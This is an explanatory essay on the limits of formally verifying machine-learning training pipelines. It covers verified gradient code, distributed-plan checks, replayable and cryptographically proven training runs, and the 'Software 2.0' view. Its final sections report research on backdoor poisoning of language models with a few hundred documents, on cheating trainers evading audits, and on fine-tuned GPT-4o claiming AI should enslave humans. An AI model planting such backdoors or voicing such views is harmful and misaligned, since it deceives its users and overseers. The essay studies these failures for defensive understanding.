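# Why a correct training pipeline does not specify what the trained weights compute

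## What would it mean to prove a training pipeline correct?

A neural network is a function that multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed non-linear operation, and repeats this over several layers. The weights determine what the network computes. Small networks have a few thousand weights and large language models have billions, so nobody sets them by hand. Instead, they are set by training, in which a program starts from arbitrary weights, compares the network's outputs with examples, and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The training pipeline is all the software that turns data into a trained model, from reading the files to saving the finished weights.

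Training pipelines are ordinary software. Engineers wrote them and know what each part should do, so it makes sense to ask whether someone could prove one correct, much as aircraft makers already prove things about flight software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes Astrée, a tool from that industry that checks C programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors such as invalid memory accesses. How much we could learn about a trained network from a similar proof about its pipeline depends on exactly what is proved.

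### The parts of a pipeline

A correct data loader delivers exactly the declared training examples, in the declared order, in small groups called batches. A correct gradient computation returns the true derivatives of the loss, which measure how fast the loss would change if each weight changed. A correct optimizer uses those derivatives to adjust the weights according to its published update rule, and does nothing else. A correct compiler translates the code into instructions for a particular chip, and those instructions compute what the source code means. The pipeline also includes code that computes the loss, spreads the work over many machines, and saves the weights and exports them for use.

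People can state these requirements very precisely. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a training library written in Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step). The paper proves that for every well-formed network whose elementary operations each come with a correct derivative rule, the standard backward pass computes exactly the gradient defined by calculus. The theorem concerns exact real numbers, and it needs extra conditions where an operation has a corner and therefore no derivative.

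Data loading can be specified just as precisely. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights whose training text is defined as one long stream, cut into windows of 4,097 tokens (word fragments). The random seed and the list of source files determine the stream's order. In a conventional loader, the order of the batches also depends on how many machines share the work, so "the declared order" has no fixed meaning until someone defines it.

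A single training step then has a simple form, which George and colleagues write roughly as

new weights = Opt(old weights, gradient of the loss on this batch, optimizer state).

The optimizer state is whatever the optimizer remembers between steps, such as a running average of past gradients. Many such steps in a row make up a training run, and the whole of it is a map:

W = T(D, A, w₀, r, c).

Here D is the data, A the architecture (the layout of the network), w₀ the starting weights, r the random seed and c the remaining settings, such as the step size and the number of steps. The result W is the list of trained weights. Given W, the network computes a function f_W from inputs to outputs.

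Three objects are easy to confuse here. The training program, T, is a text that someone can read and reason about before any data exists. The training run is one execution of T on particular machines with particular data. The learned function, f_W, is what users eventually interact with. "The gradient code is right" is a claim about the program, and "no batch went missing" is a claim about the run. "The network never mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign" is a claim about the learned function, and neither of the other two claims implies it.

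### Specifications, properties and proofs

A specification defines, independently of the program, which outputs are acceptable for each input. *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster, 2025) gives a small example in another proof assistant, Isabelle. The program multiplies a list of numbers by a constant, one entry at a time in a loop. The specification is that when the program ends, the result is the constant times the original list. Anyone who knows the specification can predict the result for the constant 3 and the list 1, 2, 3, 4 without looking at the loop.

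A property is a weaker kind of statement, which constrains some aspect of a system's behaviour without specifying all of it. For example, the absence of run-time errors is a property that a program can have even if it always computes the wrong result. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form for neural networks, which is that every input satisfying a condition P leads to an output satisfying a condition Q. Its standard example is a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This property does not constrain what the network should advise when the other aircraft comes from the side. The engineers who designed the software supplied nine properties of this kind.

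Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a stated specification or property. Urban and Miné say every such method must be sound, meaning that whatever it establishes must be true of the program's executions. They add that in practice a tool may be sound only for an idealised program, such as one that calculates with real numbers where the actual machine rounds, and that its makers must then disclose this limit.

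"Correct" therefore always means "correct with respect to this specification". If the user of Bryant and colleagues' program had wanted to divide the list by the constant, the proof would still hold, but the program would be useless to that user. The mistake is easy to spot here because the specification fits on one line and fully describes the result. Such mistakes are harder to spot in training, as a pipeline small enough to run by hand can show.

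### A pipeline with one weight

A simple example is a model that predicts y as wx, with a single weight w that starts at 0. The loss is the squared error, (wx − y)². The optimizer is gradient descent, which subtracts a step size of 0.25 times the gradient from w at each step.

If we train this on one example, x = 1 and y = 2, the loss is (w − 2)² and its derivative is 2(w − 2), so each step replaces w with w − 0.25 · 2(w − 2), which is 0.5w + 1. Each step halves the distance between w and 2. If we change y to −2 and leave the code alone, the update becomes 0.5w − 1.

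| Step | w, trained on (1, 2) | w, trained on (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −1.75 |
| limit | 2 | −2 |

The optimizer worked correctly both times, but the two learned functions approach y = 2x and y = −2x, which have opposite signs at every input except zero.

Bryant and colleagues have proved a theorem that covers both runs. Their gradient descent is a short loop that stops once the size of the gradient is at most a chosen tolerance ε. The theorem makes two main assumptions about the loss. First, the gradient must change no faster than some constant L allows, and the step size must equal 1/L. Second, the squared gradient must be at least 2μ times the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss, for some positive μ smaller than L. This condition, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, rules out flat stretches far from the minimum.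 In the example, L = 4 and μ = 2 satisfy both assumptions for either data point.

The theorem then guarantees that the loop ends, with a gradient no larger than ε, after at most

ln(2L · (starting loss − lowest loss) / ε²) / ln(1 / (1 − μ/L))

steps, rounded up. The starting loss is 4 in both runs and the lowest loss is 0. For ε = 0.01 the bound comes to 19 steps. The loop actually stops after 9, with w at about 1.996 in one case and −1.996 in the other. The specification holds in both runs, with the same bound, and neither 2 nor −2 appears anywhere in it. It could hardly be otherwise, since the theorem is about gradient descent on any loss of this kind and its authors did not know what anyone would train.

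The guarantee gets weaker for losses closer to those of real networks. Bryant and colleagues also prove a version that drops the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and assumes only that the gradient changes at a limited rate and that the loss has a lowest point. This version still guarantees a small gradient after a bounded number of steps. But a small gradient can now occur at a poor local minimum or on a plateau, so the theorem no longer guarantees even a low loss. Their theorem about the perceptron, an early learning rule that separates two classes of points with a line or plane, does mention the data. If some line separates the classes with a margin, the algorithm ends with a line that classifies every training point correctly. Usually many lines would do this, and the theorem does not determine which one the algorithm finds or how that line classifies points outside the training set.

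### Determining an output and specifying it

One could object that the code and data together already specify what the network computes. T is a map, so fixing the data, the architecture, the starting weights, the seed and the settings determines a single W, and therefore a single learned function.

Real systems satisfy this premise only with extra work. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digits, and chips that add thousands of numbers in parallel do not all add them in the same order. These small differences can grow. Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), found that changing one bit of the starting weights leads to a very different final model. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy between attempts to reproduce one training run on different platforms. PyTorch, a widely used training framework,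 offers a deterministic mode, but according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), its guarantee covers only one release on one platform.

Still, these are engineering problems, as the US Software Engineering Institute has argued in work discussed in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Engineers have gone a long way towards solving them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic low-level routines for training a frontier model. Donaghy and colleagues went further by fixing the order of every sum, the rounding of every combined multiplication and addition, the treatment of numbers very close to zero, and a random number generator that gives the same sequence on every chip. Anyone can now replay a single step of their training run on a consumer machine and compare the result bit for bit with the published one. With conventions like these written into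 the settings c, the map does fix the weights, as the objection says.

But determining an output is different from specifying it. A procedure determines an output when it leaves only one possibility. A specification defines which outputs are acceptable independently of the procedure, so the procedure can fail to meet it. Suppose that in the one-weight example someone meant to enter y = 2 but typed −2. Training determines every bit of the resulting weight, which is near −2. A replay confirms every step, the optimizer's theorem holds, and checking the pipeline against its own specification finds no errors, because the pipeline worked correctly. To call the result a mistake, one has to know that someone wanted y = 2x, which is recorded in neither the code nor the data.

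One could try to close the gap by declaring that the network ought to compute whatever T yields on these inputs. No faithful run could then produce the wrong function, even with the typing error. Such a rule is useful for catching a run that departed from the procedure, but it cannot catch a faithful run with a bad result. Donaghy and colleagues offer this kind of check when they write that a single hash (a short digital fingerprint) proves the model "was trained exactly as declared".

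A reader can predict the list-scaling program's output from its specification, without running it. A reader who has the data can also find the one-weight model's trained weight by setting 2(w − 2) to zero and solving for w, but this works only because the model is tiny. Nobody has comparable algebra for a network with 1.61 billion weights. Some special training methods guarantee properties of certain outputs. Otherwise, even someone with the complete code and data has to run the training and examine the result to learn what the network does. That examination is also laborious. Urban and Miné report that Reluplex, an early tool for proving properties of trained networks, needed several hours, and in one case more than two days, on collision-avoidance networks with only six hidden layers.

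### Formal methods before deployment

Most research has gone into that last task, proving things about networks that already exist. When Urban and Miné reviewed the field in 2021, they found only a few formal methods for the earlier stages. The methods for training aimed only at robustness, meaning that small changes to an input should not change the network's answer. Urban and Miné knew of no work on broader goals for training.

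Data preparation was in a worse state. Urban and Miné called this software the most fragile part of the pipeline, since it relies on unstated assumptions about the data and programmers tend to treat it as throwaway code that hardly needs testing. An error there can go unnoticed because the final result still looks plausible. They cited only one published method, an analysis by Urban and Müller that detects input data a program never uses, and an unpublished one that infers what a program assumes about its data. They considered verification of the entire pipeline necessary for safety-critical uses, but still far away.

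The Optlib project, one of the sources for *FormalML* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning theorems, has since formalised gradient descent and related optimization algorithms in Lean. Bryant and colleagues nonetheless describe the verification of such algorithms as still in its infancy, and their own gradient descent proofs took 1,085 lines of Isabelle for a loop of a few lines. The early stages of the pipeline are also neglected in the neighbouring field of zero-knowledge proofs, which certify cryptographically that a computation ran as claimed without revealing its private inputs. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), a survey of their use in machine learning, found comparatively little work on data acquisition, preprocessing and the integrity of training.

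Cordeiro and colleagues observe that researchers who formalise learning algorithms have so far worked in isolation from those who verify trained networks, but they expect the two lines of work are "bound to meet one day". They would like a single programming language in which people could both write a pipeline and state the properties that should hold of it. These properties include the convergence of training, the correctness of the underlying array operations, the behaviour of rounded arithmetic, restrictions on the input data, and a relation between the data and the trained weights, such as robustness. Robustness is a claim about every input in a neighbourhood of the training examples, including inputs that are not in the data. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore conclude that a network cannot learn it from data alone, so someone has to state it explicitly.

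## What have proofs about training code and training runs established?

Each existing proof covers one part of the pipeline: the code that computes gradients, the plan that spreads a training step over thousands of machines, or a particular run with its data and final weights. What we can learn from a proof about the trained network depends on which cases the theorem covers, what serves as the specification, and which assumptions the proof requires.

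### Gradient code

A bug in gradient code can survive for a long time because training often goes badly for other reasons, such as noisy data or a poorly chosen model, and engineers tend to suspect those first. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) gives an example from Theano, an early machine-learning framework. One model's loss kept diverging in the middle of training. The developers concluded that Theano itself was probably at fault only after various experiments and a comparison with other systems. When the paper appeared, nobody had found the cause or knew which other models it affected.

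Selsam and colleagues responded with Certigrad, a machine-learning system that they wrote in Lean together with a theorem defining what it means for the system to be correct. They present it as the first use of machine-checked proof in building such a system. In the paper's toy example, a programmer wants the derivative of log(1 + eˣ) but writes 1/(1 + eˣ). When the programmer tries to prove this correct, Lean computes the true derivative and leaves the equation 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) to prove. The proof fails because the equation is false, and the equation's right-hand side is the correct formula. A test at x = 0 would have missed the mistake because both sides equal one half there.

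Certigrad deals with models that draw random numbers as part of their computation. The user describes such a model as a graph whose nodes are operations, some of them random. The cost is the sum of the values at the final nodes, and the loss is the average cost over all possible random draws. A program usually cannot compute that average exactly, so it makes one draw and estimates the gradient from it. The main theorem about this estimate is

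E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇ E[cost(g, X)].

Here g is the graph, θ is the model's parameters, X is the values at all the nodes in one random draw, and bprop is the gradient that the program returns. E is the average over draws, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. The equation means that the program's gradient estimates are unbiased, which is to say that their average is the true gradient of the loss.

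A single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the loss is the expected value of (θ + z)², where a coin flip sets z to 1 or −1. The loss then equals θ² + 1, and its gradient is 2θ. At θ = 1 the gradient is 2, but the program returns 4 when z is 1 and 0 when z is −1. The theorem only requires the average of these estimates to equal the gradient, which it does.

The theorem covers every graph and every value of the parameters that satisfy four preconditions:

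- The graph is well formed. For example, no two nodes share an identifier.
- The relevant nodes have derivatives, whatever the random draws turn out to be.
- The averages in the theorem exist as integrals.
- Differentiating and averaging can change places without changing the result.

Selsam and colleagues discovered these conditions while working on the proof. The conditions on integrals came last, because the team had at first assumed slightly false versions of some mathematical facts to save time. Such shortcuts are risky in a proof assistant, where the axiom x/x = 1, without the condition that x is not zero, is enough to prove that 0 = 1. Repairing the axioms added preconditions to the theorem but required no change to the program. Applying the theorem to a particular model requires a proof that the model meets all four conditions. The team wrote a program that constructs such proofs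 and used it on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them.

The specification requires the program to return, on average, the gradient of whatever loss the user wrote down. The proof concerns exact real numbers, while the running system uses rounded ones. Selsam and colleagues concede that this substitution "technically invalidates the specification", but argue that rounding errors are a separate and well-understood problem. The running system also uses Eigen, a C++ library that they did not verify, for matrix arithmetic, so the guarantee depends on Eigen computing what the proof assumes.

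They then trained the autoencoder on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and trained the same model with the same optimizer in Google's TensorFlow. The loss fell at the same rate in both systems, and Certigrad took 7% longer per pass through the data. The comparison shows that verified gradient code need not be impractically slow. It also suggests that TensorFlow had no serious gradient bug on this model, although similar loss curves are weak evidence of that.

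The theorem holds for every θ, including the arbitrary starting weights and the weights of a useless model, so it cannot help anyone tell two sets of weights apart. The same is true of the gradient theorem of George and colleagues, which involves no random draws and gives the exact gradient.

### The plan for thousands of machines

The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers divide the work across several. They can give each machine different training examples (data parallelism), different parts of the same matrix (tensor parallelism) or different layers (pipeline parallelism), and large runs combine all three. The code that divides the work is a common source of bugs. In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) reviewed the change logs and bug reports of three training frameworks and found 25 to 28 bugs of this kind in each.

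For example, suppose a step must compute 1·3 + 2·4 = 11, and the plan gives one product to each of two machines. Machine A computes 3 and machine B computes 8. A communication step called all-reduce then adds these results and sends 11 back to both. If the code omits that step, A continues with 3 and B with 8. Neither machine crashes, and the loss may well keep falling, so the error is silent. Lu and colleagues mention a loss-scaling fault in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training library, that took developers and users months of discussion to locate.

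Ordinary testing does not work well here. Dividing a sum changes the order of the additions, so even a correct plan gives slightly different numbers from the undivided model, and a tester cannot easily tell a small bug from rounding error. For the largest models, nobody can run the undivided version for comparison.

TrainVerify avoids the comparison of numbers. It starts from the logical model f, which is the network as its developers would write it for a single imaginary device with unlimited memory. The execution plan g lists every operation and every communication between machines in one training step. Lu and colleagues call the plan equivalent to the model if

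for every input x, g(x) = f(x).

The input x includes the weights as well as the training examples. The comparison covers the whole step: the forward pass, the backward pass, the optimizer's update and the reported metrics.

To prove the equation for every input, TrainVerify replaces the numbers with symbols. In the small calculation, machine A now holds a₁b₁ and machine B holds a₂b₂. After the all-reduce, both hold a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, which is also the logical model's expression. An automatic solver, Z3, searches for values that would make the machines' expression differ from the logical model's. If it proves that none exist, the equality holds for all inputs. If the all-reduce is missing, the solver finds a counterexample.

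A model with 405 billion weights would need far too many symbols, so the system first shrinks the matrices. This works because matrix multiplication computes every entry of its result by the same formula, so a fault in how the plan handles that formula will also appear in a small matrix. Any dimension over which the operation sums must keep at least two entries, because with only one there is no addition to check. Lu and colleagues prove that if the small versions are equivalent, the full-sized ones are too. The proof relies on the operations of language models applying one formula repeatedly, at regular intervals across the data. A few operations, such as looking up a word's representation in a table, do not fit this pattern and need separate treatment.

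Deep models are also harder to verify because the symbolic expressions grow with every layer. TrainVerify therefore cuts the model and the plan into stages at matching points. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs agree and proves that the outputs agree, then links the stages into one proof. This requires a record of which fragments on which machines make up each part of the original model.

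Lu and colleagues checked plans for Meta's Llama 3 and for DeepSeek-V3 on machines with a 48-core processor and a terabyte of memory.

| Model | Weights | Time to verify the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.5 hours |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 7.5 hours |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 47 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 billion | 0.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 billion | 3.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 31 hours |

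The largest Llama plan was for 8,192 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. The largest DeepSeek plan was for 2,048 and divided the work somewhat differently from DeepSeek's own run. Two days of checking is short compared with a training run that lasts weeks. The team also planted 14 known bugs in plans for the smallest Llama model, and TrainVerify caught every one in under a minute. It also found new bugs in nnScaler, the framework it is built on. Under some plans, nnScaler split a text across machines and then encoded each fragment as if it were the beginning of the text.

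Like Certigrad, TrainVerify works with exact real numbers. Lu and colleagues assume that the low-level routines for each operation and the libraries that move data between machines are correct, and they do not cover memory-handling bugs. Users can also tell TrainVerify to allow certain deliberate shortcuts, such as averaging statistics on each machine separately. It then checks an exact version of the operation instead of the shortcut the machines will run.

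The specification is the logical model. Lu and colleagues state that they assume this model represents what its developers want, much as CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, takes the source program as given. If someone writes the loss with the wrong sign, TrainVerify will still confirm that 8,192 GPUs compute the loss as written. Because the equation holds for every x, including the weights, it is again true of every network that anyone could train with this plan.

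Later tools have made such checks faster without changing what they establish. In *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object that TrainVerify can take days and needs records that many production frameworks do not keep. Their tool, Scalify, applies rewrite rules to both versions of a model until their outputs are the same expression or no more rules apply. It checks the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 within minutes, and it found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's frameworks. If its rewrite rules are sound, Scalify will not confirm an incorrect plan, though it can fail to confirm a correct one.

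Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compare two independently written implementations of the same model, one from Hugging Face's Transformers library and one from vLLM, a system for running models quickly. They cover only running a finished model, not training it. When the solver cannot analyze a routine because it is too opaque, their tool tests a proposed rule on random inputs, so some of its "equivalent" verdicts rest partly on testing. The tool found eight previously unknown issues that developers confirmed.

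### Replaying a run

Correct code and a correct plan are not evidence that anyone ran them. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024) imagine an education start-up that pays a company with more computing power to adapt a language model with 70 billion weights to its teaching data. The company could secretly add training examples, plant a backdoor (a hidden response to certain prompts), or save money by stopping early. The start-up receives a file of weights W and wants evidence that W = T(D, A, w₀, r, c) for the data, architecture, starting weights, seed and settings it agreed to.

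The obvious way to check a training run is to repeat it. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and hashes each copy. The trainer then hashes these hashes together in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one hash remains for the whole run. An auditor repeats the training and does the same. If the two final hashes match, the weights were the same at every saved point. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes from earlier rounds of pairing, halving the disputed part of the run each time. With 1,024 saved copies, about ten comparisons locate the first interval on which they disagree. A judge can then rerun that interval to see who is at fault.

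All of this fails if honest runs differ, and they do differ across types of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software version, the same seed and every deterministic option enabled. The results still diverged, because the GPUs add the numbers in large sums in different orders. An earlier scheme, the 2021 "proof of learning" by Jia and colleagues, compared saved weights directly and had to allow for small discrepancies. Later researchers showed that a dishonest trainer could exploit this allowance to forge a proof.

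Srivastava and colleagues instead make the two runs agree exactly. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than they need and round after each operation, which removes most of the differences. Their results can still differ when a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. If they rounded to whole numbers, for example, the trainer's GPU might produce 2.4999, which becomes 2, while the auditor's produces 2.5001, which becomes 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near the boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way. Recording every decision would introduce new errors. If the trainer recorded that it rounded 2.0001 down, an auditor with 1.9999 would also round down and get 1. The threshold for "near" depends on how much two GPUs can differ after one operation, which the team determined by experiment.

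With this method, the three types of GPU produced identical weights when training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and when fine-tuning the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2. Comparing weights at every step, as in proof of learning, would have taken more than 140 times as much storage. The fixed order of sums in Donaghy and colleagues' training run serves the same purpose. The auditor still needs the data and the code for this kind of replay, and has to repeat the entire run to confirm all of it.

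### Cryptographic proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, an outsider can check a training run without seeing the data or training anything. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the data and the weights without revealing them. The trainer then produces a proof that the committed weights result from running the declared algorithm on the committed data. A trainer with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted.

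The trainer, however, needs a lot of computation, because it must prove the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update of every training step. Early systems managed only simple models such as logistic regression. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system for neural networks, needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a fairly small image classifier. Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes for a batch of 16 images. Even at 15 minutes per step, a run of 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days to prove. *zkDL* (2023) describes a faster design, which proves many layers and steps in parallel. The outsider's work grows with the square root of the amount of committed data, so a network 100 times larger takes about ten times as much work to check. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, cite a time of under a second per update for this design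 on networks of 10 million weights, which they still consider too slow for practical use.

Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove a finished model's test score instead of proving the training run. The trainer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the test sequences, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of the training. In benchmarks of the main operations, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. To keep the proof manageable, the trainer proves the score of a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers.

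A model could pass this check regardless of its history, even though the paper's title contains the words "proof of training". The auditor gains a fact about the learned function, namely its score on the chosen sequences. The proof makes that score trustworthy when the weights are secret, but like any test result, the score does not establish how the model behaves on other inputs.

### Training Witnesses

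In September 2026 Liu and Sharma published a compromise between full replay and full proof. A program runs alongside the training and keeps a tamper-evident record, called the tape. For every update, it records fingerprints of the batch of data and of the weights and optimizer state before and after. It then checks some of the updates, each with a probability of 1% in their experiments. A hash of what is already on the tape determines which ones, so the trainer cannot predict them. To check an update, the program restores the earlier state, applies the declared update rule again and compares the results. The checks run on the trainer's own machines, so the outsider does not need a matching GPU.

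Liu and Sharma prove a completeness theorem and a soundness theorem for the protocol. Under the completeness theorem, if every update followed the declared rule and the released weights come from the tape, the outsider's check accepts with probability 1. Under the soundness theorem, if k updates broke the rule, the check accepts with probability at most εᵏ, where ε bounds the chance that a single bad update goes unnoticed. The soundness theorem also makes the chance of acceptance negligible if every update followed the rule but the released weights don't come from the tape.

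If checking a bad update always exposes it, ε is 0.99, so a single bad update has a 99% chance of escaping detection. The chance that all bad updates escape falls to about 37% for 100 updates and less than 1% for 500. The system is therefore likely to catch sustained cheating but miss a single altered step.

The theorem is weaker against a trainer who designs changes to evade the fingerprint. To make the fingerprint quickly, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix, and some changes to the weights cancel out in this multiplication. Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must alter more than a handful of weights. But when the fingerprint misses a change, the check on the weights compares only one randomly chosen weight, so it catches the change only if that weight was altered. In a model with billions of weights, the guaranteed chance of this can be tiny. The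 evidence that the check resists evasion comes mainly from an experiment in which Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-weight model's behaviour on chosen texts without disturbing the fingerprint. The check flagged every model they report.

The practical version also requires trusting some software. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge, extract or modify a deliberately scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computer and signs the tape. They describe this as an engineering assumption and call their protection of the surrounding Python code "best-effort". A cryptographic substitute exists in theory but would be slower.

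In return, the method needs little extra computing. The tests covered language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, trained on two GPUs, the method added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. The outsider can check the tape on a single processor core. With 1% of updates checked, the system detected nearly all insertions, removals and substitutions of training data on the scale that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model. It also lets an outsider reliably establish that a particular text was, or was not, in the training data.

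Liu and Sharma let the trainer keep the update rule private, as long as the replayed updates match the hash of the rule to which the trainer committed. In that case, the certificate shows an outsider that the trainer followed some fixed procedure throughout, without revealing what the procedure was.

### What a perfect certificate would establish

Even if all of these weaknesses were removed, so that every step was proved with no chance of error, the arithmetic matched to the last bit, and nobody had to trust any software, the proof would establish only that W = T(D, A, w₀, r, c) for the stated inputs. The same could be proved for the one-weight model whose owner typed −2 instead of 2.

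Even with verified gradient code, a verified plan and a verified run, we would know only that the weights are what the mathematical procedure yields on the declared data, up to rounding. That is useful when a model misbehaves, because it rules out tampering and a class of bugs, and leaves the declared data, the loss, the settings and the training method as possible causes. But none of the theorems covers the inputs users might later give the network or specifies which answers would be acceptable. A claim about behaviour needs a further argument that this procedure, on this data, produces networks that behave in a certain way.

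| Work | What it guarantees | Specification | Main assumptions | What follows for the learned function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selsam and colleagues | For every admissible graph and all parameter values, sampled gradients average to the true gradient | The gradient of the user's loss, as calculus defines it | Exact real numbers, true axioms, a correct matrix library | Nothing that separates one set of weights from another |
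| Lu and colleagues | For every input, the divided training step equals the undivided one | The logical model | Exact real numbers, correct low-level routines, a logical model that expresses what its developers want | Nothing that separates one set of weights from another |
| Srivastava and colleagues | The auditor's run and the trainer's run have the same weights at every saved point | The agreed data, code and settings | An honest auditor, secure hashes, a limit on how far GPUs differ | These weights are the output of this procedure |
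| *zkDL* and similar proofs of training | The committed weights result from the declared training steps on the committed data | The declared algorithm | Secure cryptography | These weights are the output of this procedure |
| Liu and Sharma | Runs with many bad updates rarely pass, and honest runs always do | The update rule to which the trainer committed, which may be secret | Secure hashes and signatures, a signing program that the trainer cannot subvert | These weights are very probably the output of this procedure |
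| Liang and colleagues | The committed model gets the stated score | The auditor's scoring rule and test sequences | Secure cryptography, an integer copy that stands in for the model | Its score on those sequences |

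## Do the data and the optimizer act as the real program?

The theorems about gradient code and execution plans hold for every network that a pipeline could produce, so differences in behaviour between trained networks must come from the inputs to the training run. The best-known account of this treats the data as the most important input. It comes from the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, whose 2017 essay "Software 2.0" argued that neural networks are a new kind of software. People write ordinary programs, which he called "Software 1.0", as explicit instructions in a programming language. *Wasted large language models* (2026) summarises Software 2.0 as software in which the weights of a neural network encode the instructions.

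Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, a description of one of his talks, explains that an optimization process now writes the code, while developers spend less time designing algorithms and more time collecting large, varied and clean datasets, which "indirectly influence the code". *The Third Restructuring of Software Form* (2026) states the idea more strongly, as a shift from "program-specified behavior" to "data-determined behavior".

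In a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy restated his view that people specify an objective, such as classification accuracy, and gradient descent searches the space of possible programs for a network that meets it. He added that this works best for "verifiable" tasks, meaning tasks where a computer can score any attempt automatically and the system can try again many times. This kind of verification is much weaker than formal verification. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* summarizes the contrast by saying that Software 1.0 automates what people can specify, while Software 2.0 automates what they can verify.

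If the data determines a model's behaviour, changing the data while keeping the code should change the behaviour, and keeping both the same should leave it unchanged. Researchers have tested each prediction.

### The same code with different data

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran the most drastic version of the first test. They trained image classifiers once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one, keeping the step size and other settings the same. With random labels, a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" and a very similar frog "ship", so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them.

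They used two standard collections of images. CIFAR10 has 50,000 small training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. These are the results for a network design called Inception, without any of the usual measures against memorisation:

| Images | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
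| CIFAR10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The optimizer worked in all four cases, bringing the training error to zero or close to it. But the networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing on new images. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor, so it would be hard to tell from the loss curve that these networks would fail on new images.

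Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples, where d is the number of values in each example. For their cropped CIFAR10 images, this comes to about 102,000 weights. The Inception network in the experiment had 1.65 million.

In 2016 this result was mainly a problem for theories of why networks do well on new examples. Many of these theories relied on networks being able to represent only a limited range of functions, but the experiment showed that the range was wide enough to include pure memorisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from the same puzzle. The result supports Karpathy's claim, though, because the same training program produced a useful classifier and a useless one when only the labels differed.

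Random labels alter every example, but a change to a tiny part of the data can also affect what a model learns. In the largest experiments so far on poisoned training data, Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor. The models wrote normally until a trigger phrase appeared, and then produced gibberish.

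Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The 13-billion-weight models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest ones, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. It is less clear whether the same number of documents would be enough for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3. The proofs about training code and training runs would not flag a poisoned model, because the malicious documents are part of the declared data.

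The 250 documents contained the gibberish, so anyone who found them could probably guess what a model would learn from them. In other cases the learned behaviour does not appear in the data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect that they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, continuing its training on a small additional dataset of 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole.

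As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. But it also said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to people who said they were bored, although these subjects have nothing to do with code. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this sense, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. With the later GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. These percentages depend on which questions the team chose, so they do not measure how often the models would say such things in everyday use.

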